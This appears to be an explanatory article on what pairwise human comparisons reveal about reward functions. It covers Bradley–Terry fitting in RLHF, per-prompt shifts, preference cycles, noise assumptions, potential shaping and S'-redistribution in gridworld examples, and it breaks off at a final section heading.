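# What pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward function, and which differences between rewards matter

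## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and what it means to identify a reward

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models and other systems towards goals that nobody can write as a formula. People usually give this feedback by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt rather than by giving each answer a number, and developers fit the reward model to many thousands of these picks.

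Pairwise comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions, but however many comparisons people make, more than one function will fit them exactly. This is often harmless, because every function that fits leads to the same behaviour. It can cause problems when, for example, an engineer adds two learned rewards together or compares the scores of answers to different prompts. Telling these cases apart takes a little statistics and reinforcement learning theory.

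### Why people compare instead of scoring

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour and adjusts it to collect more reward, so somebody first has to define the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw no clear way to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors. They warned that a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Instead, they showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. One network learned a reward from the judgements while another learned to earn that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

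In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a chat rater who may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods in the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, but it remains the main way to teach preferences that are hard to express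 as a formula.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was trained using a reward model learned from pairwise comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model with its final layer removed and a single number as its output. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but the usual statistical model uses such disagreement to estimate how far apart two answers are in reward.

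### From a reward difference to a choice probability

That model is the Bradley–Terry model. According to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952; Zermelo's own name for the scores was "playing strengths". For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward $r$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

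$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, its chance is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

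To fit a reward model with parameters $\theta$, developers minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_l$ the one that lost. Suppose the model currently gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. If the rater picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards each other much harder than the other label would have pushed them apart. Over many raters these pushes balance. With 73 out of 100 people choosing A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, which is almost exactly 1. With 90 out of 100 it is lowest at $\log 9$, about 2.2.

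So the split among raters determines only the gap between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would have produced the same loss on every label. Fang and colleagues state the general result that the model is identifiable only up to an additive constant. Nine answers have nine scores, but the comparisons contain information about only eight independent differences between them.

The size of the gap depends on assuming that people's choices follow the logistic curve exactly. Christiano and colleagues modified the curve by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people go on making mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. Under that assumption, a 90-to-10 split implies a gap of about 2.8, while the plain model gives 2.2. The estimated gap is more than a quarter larger, although the labels and the order of the answers are the same.

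Other assumptions can fail outright. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several that real data often violate, including that a single number captures everything a person cares about and that individual raters have no effect on the result. Preferences can also run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, and then no set of scores reproduces them. Nine answers form 36 pairs, each with its own choice probability, and the eight free numbers in the answers' scores can't match every possible pattern of 36 probabilities. Even so, fitting a reward model to pairwise choices and then training against it remained the standard approach for language models in early 2026, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

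### States, actions and policies

A learned reward is a means to an end, and the end is usually behaviour. Reinforcement-learning theory breaks behaviour into steps. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$, possibly by chance. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to every such step. The *return* of a whole course of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

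$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

One route gives no reward for two steps and a reward of 10 on the third, while another gives a reward of 8 immediately and nothing afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first route has a return of 8.1, which is higher than the second route's 8. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the first route's return drops to 6.4, so the second route has the higher return.

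A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return from the starting states. There may be several optimal policies, since two actions can be equally good.

Ouyang and colleagues fitted chat into this scheme by treating it as a one-step task. The environment presents a customer's prompt, the language model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action. The language model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. With only one step there is nothing to discount, so the return is $r(x,y)$, and an optimal policy responds to each prompt with one of its top-scoring answers. In practice, training stops before the model reaches such a policy. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward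 when the model drifted from the version they had started with, so the sizes of the rewards mattered as well as their order.

### When ambiguity does no harm

Statisticians usually fix the constant that comparisons leave undetermined by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one item's score to zero. Either rule picks a single reward out of all those that fit, but it adds no information about what people prefer. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) instead kept all the rewards that fit and asked whether they differ in any way that matters.

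Their framework treats a data source as a function $f$ from a reward to the data an observer would see with unlimited samples. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, $f(R)$ is the complete list of choice probabilities. If $R^*$ is the true reward, a sensible learning method ends at some reward $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$, and the data give no reason to prefer one to the other. The function $f$ sorts all possible rewards into groups according to the data they would produce. An *invariance* of $f$ is a change to the reward that leaves $f(R)$ unchanged.

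An application gets the same treatment. Let $g$ be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. Learning $R'$ in place of $R^*$ costs nothing as long as $g(R') = g(R^*)$, so $g$ sorts the rewards into groups too, this time by their results. The ambiguity in the data is harmless exactly when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

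If the data do not distinguish two reward functions, the application must give the same result for both. Skalse and colleagues write this as $f \le g$ and call $f$ "no more ambiguous than" $g$.

Three rewards for a single prompt with two possible answers are enough to see the test at work.

| Reward | Score of A | Score of B | People choosing A | Best answer | Answers scoring above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
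| $R_1$ | 2 | 1 | 73% | A | none |
| $R_2$ | 12 | 11 | 73% | A | both |
| $R_3$ | 4 | 2 | 88% | A | none |

Bradley–Terry comparisons put $R_1$ and $R_2$ in one group and $R_3$ in another. If the application is to choose the best answer, all three rewards select A and belong in the same group. The test therefore succeeds, and a developer who learns $R_2$ when the truth is $R_1$ still chooses the best answer. But if the developer wants to show users only answers that score above 10, users see no answers under $R_1$ and both under $R_2$. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two rewards, so the developer cannot use them to apply a fixed threshold.

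The outcome also depends on the data. Raters who always pick the answer with the higher reward would choose A every time under all three rewards. Their choices could not distinguish $R_3$ from $R_1$ and $R_2$, even though its gap is twice as wide, so perfectly reliable raters would reveal less than fallible ones. Skalse and colleagues trace this to the form of the noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the rate of mistakes carries information about the distance. They add that the result depends heavily on that exact form. The random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for are one departure from it.

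Further processing can't recover the lost information. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits the object's invariances, so a policy or a ranking derived from the comparisons can't separate $R_1$ from $R_2$ either. Adding a different kind of data can separate them. If raters also marked each answer as above or below 10, those marks alone wouldn't separate $R_1$ from $R_3$, but the marks and the comparisons together would separate all three rewards. In general, when neither of two sources is at least as informative as the other, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

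Researchers usually describe groups of rewards that produce the same data by the changes that keep a reward in its group, rather than by listing the groups. Data *identify a reward up to* a set of changes if two rewards produce the same data exactly when some change in the set turns one into the other. This requires that every change in the set leave the data unchanged and that no change outside the set do so. Proving that one particular change leaves the data unchanged establishes only part of the first requirement.

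All of this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. Small data sets leave more of the reward undetermined. Fang and colleagues point out that when one item wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting score is infinite, because raising the score always improves the fit a little. A wrong model of the raters is worse, since the learned reward may then fall outside the true reward's group, and Skalse and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to match such models perfectly. Their results describe the most that a method could learn from a given kind of data.

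For any reward learned from comparisons, we need to know which changes to the reward we cannot detect from the data, and which of those changes alter the outcome that someone wants from it. With a chat reward model, the undetectable changes include adding a separate constant for every prompt, which never alters the order of the answers to that prompt. In tasks with many steps, the best-known change that preserves optimal policies is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step for some function $\Phi$ of the states. Whether we can detect this change from comparisons depends on which stretches of behaviour people compare.

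## A chat reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot why the sky is blue and gets three answers. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but muddled, and C is wrong. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, 73.1% prefer A to B, the same share prefer B to C, and 88.1% prefer A to C. A developer who knew these percentages exactly could work out the gaps between the rewards, but not the rewards themselves.

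### Why every prompt has a free constant

Take any reward $r$, choose a number $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$, and add it to the reward of every answer to that prompt. Call the result $\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two answers to the same prompt,

$$\tilde r(x,y_1) - \tilde r(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley–Terry probabilities and the training loss depend only on differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to all of those rewards changes neither. In the example, adding 10 changes the rewards from 2, 1 and 0 to 12, 11 and 10, and the three percentages stay the same. The loss stays the same for any set of labels, even if the raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the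 number added can be a different arbitrary number for each prompt. A dataset with 30,000 prompts therefore leaves at least 30,000 numbers undetermined.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, nothing else is open. Suppose that $r$ and $\tilde r$ give the same probability $p$ for every pair of answers to a prompt. The logistic function has an inverse, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns each probability back into a reward difference. The two rewards must therefore agree on every difference. Pick one answer $y_0$ as a reference, and

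$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big[\tilde r(x,y_0) - r(x,y_0)\big].$$

The bracket does not contain $y$, so it is constant for each prompt, and $\tilde r$ is a per-prompt shift of $r$. Bradley–Terry comparisons identify the reward up to a per-prompt shift.

Training finds such a reward, at least in the ideal case. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* splits the loss into two parts. The first does not depend on the reward model, and the second is the mismatch between the true choice probability and the model's, averaged over the compared pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when the mismatch is zero on essentially every compared pair.

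A trained network's score for each answer includes a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt, but the comparisons in the training data provide no information about its value. The constant makes no difference when a developer fine-tunes a language model on the reward, but it can mislead anyone who uses the scores to choose between prompts.

### Chains and cycles

Raters usually judge only some of the possible pairs. If they compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the developer can add the two log-odds, 1 + 1 = 2, and predict the missing probability, 88.1%. But if nobody has compared a fourth answer, D, with any of the others, its reward could be 5 or −5 without changing any probability in the data.

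Statisticians draw a graph with the answers as points and connect two points if somebody has compared them. The comparisons leave one constant undetermined in each connected cluster of points. Fang and colleagues note that if the whole graph is connected, one linear constraint, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, is enough to fix every score, and that this also holds for more general models of pairwise comparison. The per-prompt shift arises because raters in the standard set-up never compare answers to different prompts, so the graph has at least one cluster per prompt.

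The percentages also have to be consistent with one another. Going round the example from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds are 1, 1 and −2. They add up to zero because the rewards cancel in $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse for a connected graph in which no choice is certain. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some reward reproduces all the percentages, and it is unique up to a constant. One such reward gives C a value of 0 and every other answer the sum of the log-odds along any chain from it to C. All chains from the same answer give the same sum, because going out along one and back along another makes a cycle, and every cycle sums to zero.

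Comparisons can contradict the model only when a prompt has at least three answers, because two answers can't form a cycle. Xing attributes such contradictions to raters' limited attention, which makes them notice some differences more easily than others. In his model, the log-odds equal the true reward gap times an attention multiplier $\beta$, plus a term for habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

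One of his examples uses the same rewards, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, perhaps because C's mistake is obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so the sum around the cycle is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Any reward function would make that sum 0, so none fits these preferences. If each pair comes up equally often in training, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is the better answer and wins both of its comparisons. If the B–C pair came up a quarter as often as each of the others, the same preferences would produce a reward model that ranks A first. So when the model of how raters choose is wrong, the learned ranking can depend on which pairs the developer collected.

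Data can also pass the cycle test and still produce the wrong reward. If raters favor B's familiar format by 1.5 points, they choose as if the rewards were 2, 2.5 and 0. The log-odds are −0.5, 2.5 and −2, which sum to zero, and the reward model learns the raters' bias as though it were quality. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* describes another case, in which a developer draws winners from a good text generator and losers, independently, from a bad one. Such data always satisfy the Bradley–Terry model. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the good generator produces it and how often the bad one does, regardless of what people would think of the answer.

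Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 32 models and 15,001 votes remained. The cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. When he simulated random votes from a Bradley–Terry model, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of simulations. The departure from the model is real but small, and it weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes are also only indirect evidence about answers to a single prompt, because they rank whole models over many prompts and voters, and such pooling can create cycles by itself.

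### Majorities, frequencies and unknown noise

Suppose the developer records only which answer the majority prefers. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Cubing the rewards changes them from 2, 1 and 0 to 8, 1 and 0, but every majority stays the same. Any other strictly increasing transformation would also preserve the majorities, even if the developer used a different one for each prompt, so majority labels determine only the order of the answers to each prompt.

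Choice frequencies can rule out the cubed rewards if we know how noisy the raters are. The gap between A and B is now 7, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 99.9% of raters choose A, but only 73.1% do. If the noise can differ from pair to pair, however, the cubed rewards fit the original percentages perfectly. Multiplying the A–B gap by 1/7, the B–C gap by 1 and the A–C gap by 1/4 gives log-odds of 1, 1 and 2 again. Xing proves that, with the right multipliers, any reward that agrees with the majority on every compared pair can reproduce the frequencies.

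A middle position is to assume that a single curve of unknown shape links reward gaps to choice probabilities for all pairs. Raters split the same way on A–B and B–C, so these two gaps must be equal, which rules out rewards of 8, 1 and 0. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 do fit, with a curve half as steep. Economists call a scale *cardinal* when the sizes of its gaps have meaning and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) is the classical work on deriving such a scale from choice probabilities. With only a few answers, the probabilities determine the rewards less precisely. For example, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and rewards of 4, 1 and 0 put the three gaps in the same order, so either set can fit the same frequencies with some increasing curve.

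| What the developer knows | Add 10: 12, 11, 10 | Double: 4, 2, 0 | Cube: 8, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choices only | fits | fits | fits |
| Frequencies, with noise that may differ between pairs | fits | fits | fits |
| Frequencies, with one unknown curve for all pairs | fits | fits | ruled out |
| Frequencies, with the standard logistic curve | fits | ruled out | ruled out |

Some recent methods try to avoid assuming the logistic curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a language model directly on comparisons and, for each candidate model, searches all non-decreasing curves for the best fit. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) calls recovering the true reward "difficult, if not impossible" when the curve is unknown. Its method estimates only which of two options has the higher reward, then takes a majority vote.

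### The noise assumption sets the scale

Doubling the rewards is ruled out only in the last row of the table, because the standard model assumes that raters choose the higher-reward answer 73.1% of the time when the gap is 1, which sets the unit of reward. The probability can be written more generally as $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ measures how sharply raters respond to it. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $\beta = 1$ then produce the same choice probabilities as rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with $\beta = 1/2$. The labels depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so more of the same labels will not separate the reward scale from the raters' noise.

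To see how much $\beta$ can vary between people, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the true gaps. The fitted $\beta$ ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a gap of 1, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. For the same bars, a reward model trained on the least sensitive participant's choices would learn gaps one-sixth as wide as a model trained on the most sensitive participant's.

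The same confusion arises with chat answers, which are much harder to judge than bars. When raters split almost evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that most raters missed. Standard training treats both cases as a small reward gap. If raters pay at least a little attention to the difference, more labels can eventually show which answer is better. But by Xing's lower bound, when the gap is small, halving $\beta$ at least quadruples the number of labels needed.

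### A normal curve instead of a logistic one

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry wrote their model with positive strengths, which in today's notation are $e^{r}$. The strengths of A, B and C are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so A's chance of beating B is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73.1%. Adding a constant to all the rewards multiplies every strength by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction.

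In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a different model, in which each option makes a momentary impression on a person, equal to a fixed value plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the stronger impression. In his Case V, the noise follows the same normal distribution, or bell curve, for every option, so the difference between two impressions is also normal. A developer who accepts this model can use a table of the normal distribution to convert how often people choose one answer over another into the gap between the answers' fixed values. If people choose one answer 73.1% of the time, the gap is 0.616 standard deviations of the difference between impressions. If they choose it 88.1% of the time, the gap is 1.18.

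Under the normal model, the gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 0.616, so A and C should be 1.23 apart, but the A–C comparisons give 1.18. The model therefore predicts that 89.1% of raters prefer A to C, one percentage point more than do. The developer can use such discrepancies to partly test the curve if raters have compared every pair in some group of three answers. But the test needs a lot of data. Even if the developer knew the other two percentages exactly, it would take about 4,000 votes on A against C before the one-point discrepancy was twice its standard error.

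For pairs, Duncan Luce's theory is equivalent to Bradley–Terry, and a table in his 1959 book showed that its predictions were almost identical to those of Case V (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*). The two theories make exactly the same predictions for pairs if, in Thurstone's theory, the difference between one person's impressions of the two options follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one.

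Yellott also showed that several distributions of the noise in each impression lead to the same logistic differences, so no experiment with pairs can tell them apart. If people also pick the best of three options, only one of these distributions remains possible, the double exponential. Thurstone treated the normal curve as provisional and suggested that other researchers try other shapes, such as a triangle.

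### When each pair gets one label

So far the developer has known how often raters choose each answer. Large preference datasets rarely contain these frequencies, because usually one rater judges each pair once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that such labels amount to probabilities of 0 or 1, and that a model fitted to them without constraints would push the reward gaps towards infinity.

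In the example, one rater might prefer A to B, another B to C and a third A to C. The average loss on these three labels is 0.25 for the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and 0.10 for the cubed rewards of 8, 1 and 0. The cubed rewards fit the labels better even though they are wrong, and multiplying them by 10 would reduce the loss further.

In practice, the network's need to generalise prevents this. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have one clear and one muddled answer, and the single rater chose the clear one in 731 cases. A network that treats these pairs as alike has to give them all about the same gap, and its loss is lowest when that gap is about 1. In effect, it estimates a frequency from pairs that were each judged only once. But the gap then depends on which pairs the network treats as alike, and the identification proof does not address that. A network with enough capacity to memorise every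 pair could widen the gaps again.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how well this works on artificial data, where they knew the true rewards. They measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the reward gaps, ignoring which option was ahead. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the correlation left plenty of room for improvement but was clearly above zero, so the training learns something about preference strength from choices alone.

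### Getting preference strength from other signals

ResponseRank adds a second source of information to each comparison, such as how long the rater took to decide. People tend to choose faster when one option is much better. But some raters are generally faster than others, so the method compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by the same rater, and uses only the order of the times in each group.

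Suppose one rater picks A over C in 1.2 seconds and A over B in 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank puts the A–C comparison first, the A–B comparison second, and a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 last. The score of each comparison is the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser. The method then uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings by filling one place at a time, with chances proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of this ranking is

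$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49.$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings more probable. The dummy item pushes winners above losers, and the order of the comparisons pushes the A–C gap above the A–B gap. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix judgements with and without a strength signal.

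On the artificial data, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. For real chat data, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Ranking the pairs by how far the four agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points, and matched ordinary training's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking them by whether raters called their preference slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times performed poorly. Raters also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, and the researchers suspect that this extra work obscured the signal.

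Response times were useful in Xing's data on tilted bars, where people only had to choose. The average time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the gap, while the response time gave a small but measurable amount. The most successful signal on MultiPref was agreement among four raters, which is a rough choice frequency that datasets with one label per pair lack.

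### Poems and code

A strength signal doesn't remove the free constant. ResponseRank works with differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the rewards of all three answers leaves every score in its rankings unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore conclude that a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code, gives no grounds for comparing rewards between the two domains. They add that ResponseRank inherits this limitation from Bradley–Terry.

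A neural network's scores in different domains are somewhat linked, because it uses the same parameters for every input and may apply what it learned about, say, clear writing in one domain to the other. No label directly tests whether this transfer is correct, since each label compares two answers to the same prompt. If the model scores a poem 3 and a program 1, another model could score them 3 and 11 and fit every comparison equally well.

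## Gridworld rewards that differ but call for the same behaviour

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change how the answers rank. In a task with many steps, a reward can change much more than this and still have the same optimal policies. But sometimes two rewards share their optimal policies only because of how a particular environment works, and their optimal policies differ once the environment changes.

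*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both situations with four rewards, called Sparse, Dense, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. At each step a simulated robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is, and the reward depends on the square it leaves and the square it enters. Sparse and Dense look very different, but Dense is a rescaled version of Sparse with potential shaping added, so the two have the same optimal policies. Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but not if the robot sometimes slips in the wrong direction. Someone who trained a policy on each of these two rewards and watched both policies on a grid without slipping could wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

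### Why potential shaping leaves the best route unchanged

The function $\Phi$ in the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is called the potential. Engineers use shaping to guide a learning program towards a distant goal by rewarding it for progress before it gets there.

Suppose the robot starts in one corner of the grid and the goal is the opposite corner. The robot gets a reward of 10 for stepping into the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route takes four steps and has a return of $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. Let the potential of a square be minus the number of steps to the goal, so it rises from −4 at the start to 0 at the goal.

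| Step | Distance to the goal | Original reward | Added reward | New reward | New reward after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 → 3 | 0 | 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 3 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 → 0 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 11.0 | 8.02 |

The new return is 11.29, exactly 4 more than before. If the robot instead takes one step forward, goes back to the start and then follows the shortest route, its return also rises by 4, from 5.90 to 9.90. A robot that moves back and forth between the first two squares forever gains 4 as well, which is the discounted sum of added rewards that alternate between 1.3 and −0.6.

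The general calculation for a run of $n$ steps shows why the gain is always the same:

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G + \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state in between is added when the robot enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms have the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel, and only the first and last potentials remain. The last term also disappears. If the run never ends, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, and if it does end, the terminal state has a potential of zero by definition. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is 4 in the example. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the expected return of every policy changes by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, including which one is best.

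The argument also works from any later state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same number, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. In the one-step chat task, the episode ends after the answer, so shaping adds $-\Phi(x)$ to the reward for any answer to prompt $x$. The per-prompt shift is therefore potential shaping with $c(x) = -\Phi(x)$.

The condition on terminal states matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant $c$ to every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$. This doesn't change the optimal behaviour in a task that never ends. But if the robot in the example earns an extra 2 per step until it reaches the goal, avoiding the goal forever has a return of 20, while the shortest route has a return of 14.17.

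The discount factor in the shaping term also has to match the one in the task. If an engineer computes the rewards in the table with $\gamma = 0.9$ and then trains the robot with $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortest route has a return of 14.2, but moving back and forth between the first two squares forever has a return of 35.5. Such a mismatch could easily arise when rewards are learned from human behaviour. Most methods for learning them assume a constant discount factor, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows.

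### Other additions can change the optimal policy

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping, which adds a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. They also proved that any added reward not of this form changes the optimal policies for some original reward and some dynamics. Gleave and colleagues state the result more strongly, saying that in such a case no policy is optimal both before and after the change.

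Suppose two routes lead from the same starting square to the same final square in the same number of steps, and an added reward gives 3 more to the first route than to the second. Potential shaping can't do this, because it adds the same amount, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, to both. If these routes are the only options in an environment and the second is better by 1 under the original reward, the addition makes the first better by 2 and so changes the optimal policy.

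Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions of this kind. For example, suppose an engineer gives the robot on the grid a bonus of 5 for every step closer to the goal and no penalty for stepping away. The shortest route then has a return of 24.5. Moving back and forth between the first two squares forever earns the bonus on every second step and has a return of 26.3, so the robot gets a higher return by never reaching the goal. Potential shaping avoids this by penalising the step back.

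An engineer can also multiply every reward by the same positive number $\lambda$, which multiplies every policy's expected return by $\lambda$ and so preserves the ranking of policies. Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if scaling, shaping, or both can turn one into the other, so that $R_2 = \lambda R_1 + F$ for some shaping term $F$.

Sparse and Dense meet this condition. The condition doesn't depend on how the robot's moves work, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies with or without slipping.

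### Slippery moves and S'-redistribution

Path and Cliff do not meet the condition. When the robot is likely to slip, the optimal policy for Cliff follows the top row of the grid instead of the middle one. This route incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a cliff with a reward of −4. If we ignore discounting and anything that happens after a fall, the detour is better when the total chance of falling is above about 25%. When the chance is zero, the cliff has no effect on the choice of route.

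Someone who knows how often the robot slips can also make changes to the rewards that would be unsafe without this knowledge. Suppose a move takes the robot across a gap 80% of the time and lets it fall the other 20%. Crossing earns 1 and falling earns −4, so the move earns 0 on average. Two other pairs of rewards have the same average.

| Reward | Crossing | Falling | Average with 20% falls | Average with 50% falls |
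|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |

Skalse and colleagues call such a change S'-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states $s'$ of an action while preserving

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')\big],$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ is the probability distribution over next states. If the robot falls 20% of the time, the three rewards in the table give every policy the same expected return, even though the last one rewards falling and penalises crossing. The returns of individual runs do change, so a person who compared single runs could detect the difference. S'-redistribution also allows any change at all to the rewards of impossible moves, since these have probability zero and don't affect the average.

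Skalse and colleagues prove that the values of actions determine the reward function except for S'-redistribution. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. It equals the average reward of the first step plus the discounted average value of the next state and action. A researcher who knows all these values can subtract the discounted term from $Q(s,a)$ to get the average reward of each action in each state. But the values don't determine how that average is divided among the possible next states.

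### Agreeing on the best policy or on the whole ranking

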